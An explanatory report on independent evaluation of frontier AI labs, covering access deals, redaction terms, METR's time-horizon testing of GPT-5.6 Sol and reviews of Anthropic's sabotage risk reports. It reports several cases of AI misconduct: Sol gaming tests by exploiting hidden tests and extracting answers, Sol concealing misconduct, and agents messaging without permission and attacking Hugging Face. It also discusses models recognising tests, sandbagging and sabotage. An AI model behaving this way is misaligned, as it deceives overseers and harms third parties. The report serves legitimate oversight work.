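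The pilot ran for 16 working days, from 21 July to 11 August. The AEF-1 standard's figure is 20 or more, though developers are free to ignore it. Apollo's period at OpenAI is much longer, at four months, and Amodei promised that access at Anthropic would be permanent. Long visits take up employees' time and let outsiders learn a lot about a company's plans, but late data can easily ruin short ones. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They needed six days over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps, as Reuters reported in The Indian Express.

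The size of the team also matters. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said of METR's team, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank supervision, and Krell replied that large banks get whole teams of examiners. He thinks the six will spend most of their capacity just keeping up with documents. If so, broad access may add less than it seems to, because METR will never read most of what it is allowed to open.

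An agreement also needs rules for ending it. A developer will want to be able to remove an evaluator who leaks. The evaluator will fear being removed before finishing work on a damaging finding, and the obvious protection is a right to publish even after access ends. Press reports of the 2026 arrangements describe no such protection.

Evaluators may soften their work simply because they hope to be invited back. METR and Redwood admitted to a similar pressure, saying that the risk of deterring developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the Hugging Face report. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

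### Confidentiality, redaction and publication

A contract can give an evaluator a generous right to publish but define nearly everything the evaluator sees as confidential, which would leave the evaluator able to publish little more than a verdict. Reuters saw one contract that can bar an evaluator from including confidential information in its reports without the developer's consent. But a developer would show very little to an evaluator who had promised no secrecy.

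Some evaluators restrict themselves further. METR tells its staff not to use non-public information when commenting on developers. It also tells them to avoid sweeping statements outside official communications, such as saying that no lab is close to being able to do a certain task. This is sensible, because an offhand remark from a well-informed person can reveal a secret. But it also keeps some of the best-informed outsiders quiet in public arguments about what the companies can do.

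When a developer redacts a report, readers need to know why and whether the evaluator agreed. Anthropic can require METR to make narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question them without revealing what was removed. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, legally privileged information (mostly communications with lawyers) and model architecture (the design of the network) as grounds for redaction. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* says that all three remain off limits to METR. This affects whether METR can take an unusual architecture into account and leave the details out of its report, as it could if CNA is right, or will never learn about the architecture, as would happen if NDTV is right.

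OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. A reader might therefore learn that training rewarded subversion in some episodes without seeing any of those episodes. This is much better than publishing nothing, but the reader has to trust Apollo instead of OpenAI.

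The summer pilot had the weakest terms. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose that it had. A reader of such a summary cannot tell whether the evaluators found little or OpenAI redacted a lot. Both organisations said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

A right of approval goes further than redaction because it lets the developer block a report entirely. Developers reasonably fear that evaluators will misunderstand their systems or reveal a vulnerability before it is fixed. Letting developers read the draft in advance and giving them a fixed period for repairs would address most of this concern. The period needs a limit because findings go out of date. METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and METR's *Updates* page dates the reviews to 20 October and 5 November. By then METR had already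 published its evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

Even a developer with no veto can influence a report by commenting on the draft. After OpenAI's feedback on the Hugging Face investigation, METR (2026) made corrections and edited the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". Some of this is ordinary fact-checking, but emphasis largely determines what a journalist takes from a long report, so METR's disclosure of the edits was useful. METR and Redwood said that, apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was removed.

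### The three arrangements compared

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public. The top tier adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights. METR was the only evaluator in the top tier when Anthropic announced the scheme on 15 October.

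SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Faculty's partnership is also at an early stage. Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps the right to approve new evaluators' reports while they learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship. That reason fits SecureBio poorly, because SecureBio had already published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report. The danger of publishing details about weapons would be a better reason. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review.

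OpenAI's agreements of 16 November set four separate tasks. Apollo is assessing the claims about subversion described earlier. METR's first assessment covers a single training run, within which METR sets its own priorities. It has agreed only provisionally with OpenAI on a further assessment of the company's monitoring. According to ITPro, Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests OpenAI runs in post-training (the later training stages that shape a model's behaviour). Goodfire will help monitor and debug training runs. The table mostly gives Apollo's terms, which are the most detailed.

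| | METR at Anthropic (October 2026) | Four evaluators at OpenAI (November 2026) | METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI (July to August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Apollo: six | One from each organisation |
| Duration | "Permanent", as Amodei pledged | Apollo: four months | 16 working days |
| Models and checkpoints | Tools and systems roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's risk-assessment teams | Apollo: selected models and checkpoints. METR: checkpoints from one run | Not reported |
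| Chain of thought and training data | As above | Apollo: available reasoning, rewards and relevant data. METR: records of the model's attempts in that run | Not reported |
| Code and documents | As above | Some source code and documentation, depending on the task; no Slack | Internal code and documentation |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Apollo: employees OpenAI has approved; others only after telling OpenAI | Some technical staff |
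| Devices and premises | Company hardware and office space | Apollo works inside OpenAI; rules on devices not reported | OpenAI devices kept on site; escort |
| Redaction | Narrow categories; METR can dispute cuts publicly | Apollo: confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect | Sensitive information; evaluators could not independently disclose cuts |
| Publication | No prior approval | Apollo: two reports; interview material needs attestation or independent proof | Broad summary only; full report private |
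| Termination | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

METR took part in all three, so differences between the evaluators explain little of the variation in the terms. OpenAI's redaction terms improved between July and November. Its access terms are harder to rank because Apollo gets more time and training records than the pilot's researchers did, but for a narrower set of questions.

### The October negotiations

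The September pledges left the contracts to be written, and the companies' first drafts were much less generous. Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported in The Indian Express that as recently as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed, according to one person. A week later, Anthropic announced its agreement with METR, which gave the company no veto over publication.

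Anthropic told Reuters that "significant control" did not accurately describe all its discussions and work with evaluators. It said it had made clear, in current conversations with evaluators it had worked with before, that they control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

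Neither reply flatly contradicts the report. Anthropic's denial covers "all" of its discussions, and the company confirmed that it wanted approval rights over newcomers. A company could give up approval over a full text and still control much of its content. OpenAI's description of its standard practice is also hard to reconcile with the summer pilot, in which METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions. OpenAI may have changed its practice after August, or it may not have regarded the pilot as standard.

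In September, evaluators set out minimum conditions in a public letter, which more than 200 researchers have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. They called for independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access.

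METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also explains what the access is for, dividing the work into three analyses. The first examines a developer's internal incidents and whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. The second assesses whether the developer's internal agents could cause serious harm without being caught, and the third estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's research. All three require more than access to the finished model. To study suppressed evidence of misalignment, for example, an evaluator needs records of what the model did before training corrected it.

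The autumn agreements only partly meet METR's own standards. Both let evaluators be open about redactions and limits. TecnoAndroid reports that Apollo considers permission to explain the terms and limits of its work an essential part of its deal with OpenAI. OpenAI's terms fall furthest short on private interviews.

### How far the trade-secret argument goes

An evaluator who spends months inside a frontier developer learns which training methods work, which ones failed and what is coming next, and will still know this after leaving, even without taking any equipment. The people who spoke to Reuters said the companies worry that embedded staff could take such information to rivals. METR, for example, works inside Anthropic and has agreements with OpenAI at the same time. A leak could harm safety as well as profits if it helped a less careful developer catch up.

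Evaluators are also tempting targets for hackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using publicly available models, and later probed METR's infrastructure for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either incident.

METR guards against leaks by limiting what its own staff know. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see what that model writes. They refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and avoid naming its developer even among themselves. New staff practise keeping secrets under mock questioning, and METR logs slips and near-misses. These measures make accidental leaks less likely and limit the damage a dishonest employee could do, but even an honest researcher will remember what they saw.

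Reuters reported two further measures under discussion. One would have the developer's employees observe embedded teams at work, which would rule out private interviews while an observer was in the room. The other would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That seems reasonable for individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would seriously weaken oversight, because there are so few competent evaluators and a group that has seen two companies' safeguards is better placed to notice when one company's are poor.

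Editorial control over evaluators' reports is a poor way to prevent leaks, because a researcher who wanted to pass secrets to a rival would do it outside the report. Such control only stops the report itself from revealing secrets, and narrow redactions can do that without giving the developer any say over the conclusions.

Publication terms are hard to agree on when the evidence for a finding is itself a trade secret. Suppose an evaluator finds that a new training method makes a model's reasoning unreadable. To prove this publicly, the evaluator would have to describe the method, which may be the most valuable thing the company owns. An evaluator with a right to explain redactions can still warn that a method in current use has this effect and say that the developer withheld the details. Other researchers could not replicate the finding, but they would know what to ask about. Under the terms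 of the summer pilot, the developer could have removed the finding and any sign that something had been removed.

### Whether OpenAI has met Altman's pledge

Altman promised "employee-like access" in September. In November, OpenAI offered "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's frontier assurance work, called this "deep access". That may be fair for the agreed questions, since few outsiders have seen a developer's training records.

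Critics object mainly to how little of the company the agreements cover. Von Arx said that the evaluators have "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seem to have permission to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety staff whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, wrote that Altman's promise was "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He has reason to resent OpenAI, but he was also its technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, so he knows better than most how it treats evaluators. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of evaluators but concludes that the agreements don't meet Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the promise. The accord is much easier to satisfy because it does not specify how independent reviews should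 work.

Besides citing the lack of standards, OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that it has a process for giving evaluators statements about things they learn informally. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights of access and disclosure.

OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise of "employee-like" access on any ordinary reading of the words. Its own employees don't see everything either, so the phrase might mean the access of an employee assigned to a single project, but even that employee can presumably use Slack and talk to a colleague without first informing the company. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, though Apollo may have no way of telling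 if OpenAI does so. OpenAI has come closer to providing the "editorial independence" it endorsed later in September, since Apollo reaches its own conclusions and can explain what is missing, but the attestation rule is a serious exception.

The lack of standards doesn't explain the shortfall, because a month earlier Anthropic, which also had no industry standard to follow, gave METR roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams.

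## Testing the models and deciding how far the results can be trusted

Good access does not guarantee a valid measurement. On 26 June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model. METR produced three estimates of the model's ability, the highest more than twenty times the lowest, and considered none of them robust. METR was unusually open about the reasons, so the evaluation is a good guide to how such tests work and where they fail.

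### Choosing the threat and the tasks

An evaluator first has to decide which danger to test for. METR wanted to know whether Sol could fully automate AI research, and whether it met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. METR focused more on Sol's capabilities than on its alignment, because it thinks current models' limited capabilities do more than their alignment to reduce the risk of a catastrophic loss of control.

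METR's usual measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it predicts a model will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes, which is usually much shorter. The suite METR used for Sol consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR (2026) enlarged it in January to 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or longer.

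A test score doesn't measure a threat well if the tasks don't resemble it. The usual sign of this is that models do well on the test and badly at the real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, which is untrue of much research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Even the lowest of METR's three estimates for Sol would predict success on more than half the tasks in both groups. Success also varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks at the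 research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

Scores in one field are also a poor guide to scores in another. In January, METR (2026) noted that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. An evaluator worried about a model that operates office programs would learn little from the software figure.

METR has been changing its tasks in response. In September METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on only five tasks, including a contest in AI research and a set of conceptual arguments. Its November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks to the main suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Such tasks look more like research,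 but people have to judge the answers, and they don't always agree.

### Getting the right version and its best performance

The version of a model that customers use refuses many dangerous requests, so a low score on a weapons test may reflect refusal rather than inability. To measure ability, evaluators need a version that doesn't refuse. OpenAI gave METR both Sol's final checkpoint and a version it called "railfree". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes testing whether a "helpful-only" variant, which had reduced safety training, could run a covert influence campaign. To test the safeguards, evaluators need the same version that customers will get.

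Refusals in the transcripts are the obvious sign that the wrong version was tested. But METR had to trust OpenAI about which model was answering, because it reached Sol through an API, a connection for sending requests to a model over a network.

The evaluator then tries to get the model's best performance, a step researchers call elicitation. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's method. Staff first try the model on a small "dev set" of tasks, where they choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then move to a larger, separate test set. If they adjusted the harness on the test tasks, the score would partly measure how well the harness fit those tasks.

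Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. Evaluators have reason to suspect it when a model fails very easy tasks, formats tool calls incorrectly, or runs out of tokens partway through a task. They can never rule it out, because someone may later build a better harness. OpenAI helped METR with elicitation by giving it a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding harness.

### Running the tasks and reading the transcripts

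METR runs the model six times on each task, or roughly 1,000 runs in total. These could in theory finish in about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks and some tasks need repair.

METR then fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a human needs for a task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve, the predicted odds of success are

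*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*h* / *t*)^β

When the task length *t* equals the horizon *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success. With a horizon of 12 hours and β = 1, it has a one-in-three chance of completing a 24-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a three-hour one. To estimate *h* well, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than *h*, including some that the model usually fails.

All of this assumes that a model passed by doing the task, but scores alone may not reveal cheating. METR therefore searches the transcripts for it, using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the flagged runs. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code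 that revealed the expected answer.

METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested on the same harness. The estimate of Sol's time horizon depended mostly on how METR treated those runs.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
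| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Counting cheating as failure measures how well Sol works within the rules, but understates its ability if it could have solved the same tasks without cheating. Counting it as success gives Sol credit for breaking the test, a real and worrying skill that the tasks were not meant to measure.

Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. No task in the suite took longer than 30 hours when METR (2026) reviewed its statistics in March, so a figure of 71 or 270 hours comes from extending the curve far beyond the data.

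Even 11.3 hours could be too high, since any cheating the reviewers missed counted as success. The cheating rate also doesn't depend only on Sol. METR believes that its prompts and the exact wording of its instructions can affect how often models cheat, so another evaluator might have seen a different rate.

### Reporting the uncertainty

A wide interval doesn't matter if every value in it leads to the same decision. In November 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. Despite that wide range, METR could still call the model a low-risk, incremental improvement.

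As models approached the limit of the suite, the intervals became too wide for that. Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so the suite had few tasks left that could show where its ability stopped. David Rein of METR insisted that it was no exaggeration to call the estimate "extremely noisy". METR now warns that any figure above 16 hours from that suite is unreliable.

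The published intervals also leave out some sources of error, which METR examined in March using Opus 4.6:

- METR took the real data and pretended that the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's record but cut its horizon from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on trivial tasks force the fitted curve to be shallow, and a shallow curve takes longer to fall to 50%.
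- About 15% of the tasks are public, so a model might have seen them in training. Without them, the horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the drop only reflects how much a few tasks can matter.
- The human times are rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about three times the "true" length of a task. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' horizons by around 30%, but METR could not exclude anything from no change to 60%.

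METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any of these, and the intervals do account for that. It also found that other reasonable methods of analysis generally gave results inside the intervals. Small differences between models are still close to meaningless. METR wrote in January that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

### Three successes in ten runs

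Small samples make test results hard to interpret even when nobody disputes the scoring. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a cyber range, a simulated network that the model tries to attack. One checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and a later one in 6 of 10, but ten runs each are too few to conclude that the success rate doubled.

If a model's true success rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of exactly *k* successes in ten runs is C(10, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to pick which *k* runs succeed. The exact 95% interval for three successes extends from the rate at which three or more would happen only 2.5% of the time to the rate at which three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. The last two rows of the table are invented to show how more runs would narrow the interval.

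| Successes | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 21% to 40% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 70% |

The first two intervals overlap heavily, but that doesn't prove the difference is due to chance, so it is better to compare the two results directly. If the checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them in twenty runs, chance would split the nine at least as unevenly as six to three about 37% of the time. These runs alone therefore do not establish that the later checkpoint is better. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, the institute would need about 42 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

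The runs show that both checkpoints can carry out the attack. For many decisions this matters more than how the two compare, because an attacker can try again. Even at a true success rate of 7%, ten attempts would give about a 52% chance of at least one success.

These intervals also apply only to this one range. Ten more runs on the same simulated network would provide little evidence about other networks, because a model's results depend heavily on the task. Among METR's tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR accounts for this variation in its intervals by resampling groups of similar tasks as well as individual runs, but an institute with a single range cannot resample across tasks.

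### What an overseer could still conclude about Sol

METR judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, could not fully automate AI research, and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold. METR's own measurement could not support this judgment, so it relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. An overseer should therefore treat the conclusion as expert opinion based partly on unverified evidence.

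The opinion has held up so far. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Sol later scored 162 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-6 Astra at 166. A model that could really do 270-hour tasks in June would probably not have been third so soon. If Sol cheated on some of those benchmarks too, its score without cheating would be even lower.

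The failed measurement can still give an overseer a lower bound on Sol's capability. Under the strictest scoring, the interval began at five hours, so an overseer could plan on Sol being at least that capable, provided the reviewers caught most of the cheating. The test could not show that Sol was incapable of much longer tasks. An overseer could also conclude that Sol cheats readily when a task allows it, and that finding does not depend on the curve.

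OpenAI had noticed the model Sol cheating and concealing misconduct, and had told METR. This somewhat reassured METR, which thought the company would probably notice worse tendencies too. METR added that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection.

This reasoning makes sense if someone can separately check how much the monitoring catches, though it can sound as if no evidence would ever count against the worry. METR said that such a check is impossible in a traditional test before release. But catching overt misbehaviour is only weak evidence that a company would catch hidden misbehaviour. METR's reassurance also rested partly on OpenAI's "extensive monitoring", and METR and Redwood found several vulnerabilities in that monitoring the same summer.

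OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to interpret the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### When a model recognises the test

METR saw Sol reason about its evaluation environment and show "substantial situational awareness". Such awareness weakens a reassuring result much more than it weakens an alarming one.

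Suppose a model would sabotage its developer in 10% of real opportunities, and an evaluator stages 100 opportunities. If the model can't tell that they are staged, the chance that it behaves well in all of them is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, so a clean result would be excellent evidence that the model's sabotage rate is below 10%. But suppose the model recognises nine in ten staged opportunities and behaves well in those. It then sabotages in only 1% of the staged opportunities, and the chance of a clean result rises to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so a clean result would be very little evidence of safety. A single act of sabotage would be alarming in both cases.

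Alarming test results can be misleading, because a model that takes an artificial scenario for a game might do things it would never do if it thought the situation was real. Evaluators should therefore check what the model appeared to believe at the time. Good behaviour and low scores on tests of dangerous skills can also mislead, because a model that recognised the test could behave well or underperform on purpose.

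Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental OpenAI training run. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) graded 3,000 outputs from each of six open models on a set of honesty tests. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs expressed no awareness of being evaluated, and at most 0.2% expressed it clearly or adapted to it. These low figures do not show that the problem has lessened, because they come from a different test on different and mostly much smaller models.

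Researchers usually measure a model's awareness of being tested by having a language model search its chain of thought for explicit remarks, which misses any awareness the tested model doesn't write down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) points out that recent system cards report falling rates of stated awareness. Those falling rates could mean that models notice tests less often or only that they mention it less often.

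Methods that read a model's internal activity might settle this, but researchers can't easily check them without knowing when a model has recognised a test and not said so. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a marker in its final answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, while keeping both the marker and any mention of the test out of its reasoning. They could then check the methods' results against the marker. They concluded that current methods do not yet reliably detect unspoken awareness, even when the model relies on simple cues. Because they trained this behaviour deliberately, awareness that arises by itself may be easier or harder to find. Still, the result is discouraging, since Apollo Research had hoped that white-box access would soon let evaluators find such awareness.

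Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in contexts where they believe nobody is watching, KPBS reported. In the same story, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research was more positive. He thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models are not gaming their tasks to pursue any very long-term goal. They can both be right, since Mallen is describing today's models and Selsam is describing how things are changing. For now, evaluators should report how often a model mentioned being tested, and give more weight to what models did in real use, which nobody staged.

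### How long a result lasts

A leading model kept its place in the rankings for something like ten weeks. METR published its evaluation of Sol in late June. By September, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had passed Sol on Epoch's index, and by mid-November their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, topped it. Fable 5.2 had also just overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on another index, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* said that the frontier had "changed hands again".

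A time-horizon test of one or two weeks fits easily into that period, but the deeper assessments don't. METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and published its report on 5 November. Anthropic finished training one new internal model in August or September and another in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Apollo's four months at OpenAI will probably outlast at least one generation of models. Evaluators also can't test everything. METR lists no model evaluation between Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in late September, and in early September it still had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

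A result can also expire while the model keeps its name. Brundage and colleagues, who want findings to lapse when their assumptions fail, mention changes to the surrounding software and in how people use a system. For a model test, a workable list of triggers would be:

| Change | What it undermines |
|---|---|
| New weights, including further training of the same model | Every test result for the old version |
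| A better harness, new tools or a larger allowance of text | Findings that the model can't do something |
| Weaker safeguards, or access for more people | Findings that misuse is unlikely |
| Test tasks leak into training data | High scores on those tasks |
| More frequent signs of evaluation awareness | Findings that the model behaves well |
| A serious incident that the tests should have predicted | The relevant finding, and other results from the same method |

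An evaluator can't repeat a two-week test after every small update. Instead, they can rerun a fixed set of tasks automatically and order a full retest if the score changes by more than chance would explain. They need enough runs to detect such a change. With only ten, they would often miss even a doubling of the success rate.

A finding that a model has a dangerous ability usually stays valid longer than a finding that it lacks one. If a model has carried out a network attack once, a new harness won't take the ability away, so no one can set the finding aside unless the developer retrains the model or restricts its use. A finding that the model cannot carry out the attack may hold only until someone gives it better tools.

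## Examining a company's records, staff and incidents

Even a perfect test of a finished model would not cover the risks of internal use that Apollo Research pointed to. It also could not show how well a company guards its models or what its managers decide when something goes wrong. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before deployment was not an adequate framework for managing AI risk.

Tests of a model cannot show whether its developer resumed work too soon after an incident. On 4 July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents sent so much traffic through Artifactory, an internal server from which they download software, that it went down. By OpenAI's account, given in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the company paused some evaluations, dealt with a flaw that had let agents gain administrator access, switched to a fresh copy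 of the server on 6 July and approved a restart on 7 July. The next day, agents were using the new server to exchange messages without permission, and on 11 July they began attacking Hugging Face. To judge whether it was reasonable to restart so soon, an overseer would have to read the security team's findings, learn who approved the restart and ask what they knew.

Records can also reveal old failures. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that it had previously missed an eleven-month gap in a classifier (a program that screens for dangerous content), according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

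Each kind of internal evidence has its own weaknesses:

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Risk report | The company's whole argument and the facts it depends on | The company chooses what to include |
| Logs and transcripts | What a model did, and often the reasoning it wrote | Gaps, and far more text than people can read |
| Incident records | What went wrong and how staff responded | Fewer records may only mean poorer record-keeping |
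| Records of training decisions | Whether training rewarded or concealed bad behaviour | Staff may not know the effects of their own changes |
| Interviews | Which records exist, and whether staff believe the official account | Few or hand-picked interviewees, and faulty memories |

METR has used all of these in four kinds of review, one of them with help from Redwood Research.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

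In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions a model takes by itself that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report considered nine ways sabotage could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data. It also claimed more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

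A small METR team started work on 20 August and published its findings on 28 October in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The team had to decide whether Anthropic's evidence supported the company's conclusion. It read an unredacted draft of the report, a critique of that draft by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, and sample data from earlier alignment tests. It could question staff in a shared Slack channel. Anthropic also let it ask Apollo Research about an early checkpoint of Opus 4 that Apollo had tested.

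Much of METR's reasoning depended on facts that only Anthropic knew, so METR sent the company an "assurance checklist" of ten assumptions to confirm or deny. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability. Another was that training had not made the model's written reasoning look more innocent than it was. METR also asked Anthropic to let employees see the answers, which would give anyone who knew of an error a chance to object.

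METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers and so could not repeat the official account. Anthropic appealed for volunteers on Slack and allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately. But METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's beliefs did not differ substantially from the company's answers, which is reassuring but very weak evidence.

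The checklist mattered most on a question about training. Anthropic first answered that it had put a negligible amount of training pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic seems not to have known its own training well enough, and nothing suggests that it lied. An evaluator who accepted the first answer would still have passed on a false assurance about whether the model's reasoning could be trusted.

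An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version listed 9 and 3, partly because Anthropic had improved its report in the meantime. The three significant ones were:

- A model might pursue bad aims without ever writing them down, especially if training had discouraged it from doing so.
- Anthropic overstated how confidently it could rule out that Opus 4 had recognised its alignment tests.
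- Anthropic did not explain how it had judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. Both might be easy at a company that took no precautions.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It based this partly on experience with earlier models and on Opus 4's limited abilities, so the same objections would matter more for a stronger model.

METR compared the redacted and unredacted versions and found the cuts justified, based on their extent, the reasons for them, the balance between commercial interest and transparency, and their effect on METR's conclusions. Anthropic had marked each cut where it occurred, so readers knew the rest of the text was intact. The only cuts that affected METR's assessment concerned differences between model generations, including how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic disclosed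 that it had given METR an estimate of this, though METR could not directly verify it.

The 2026 reviews were less favourable. In March, METR assessed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one from 11 February and a revision from 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) said that the revision generally presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places. In May, METR reviewed a section of another Anthropic report, which argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* said, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". METR rejected the argument but did not find that the risk was high.

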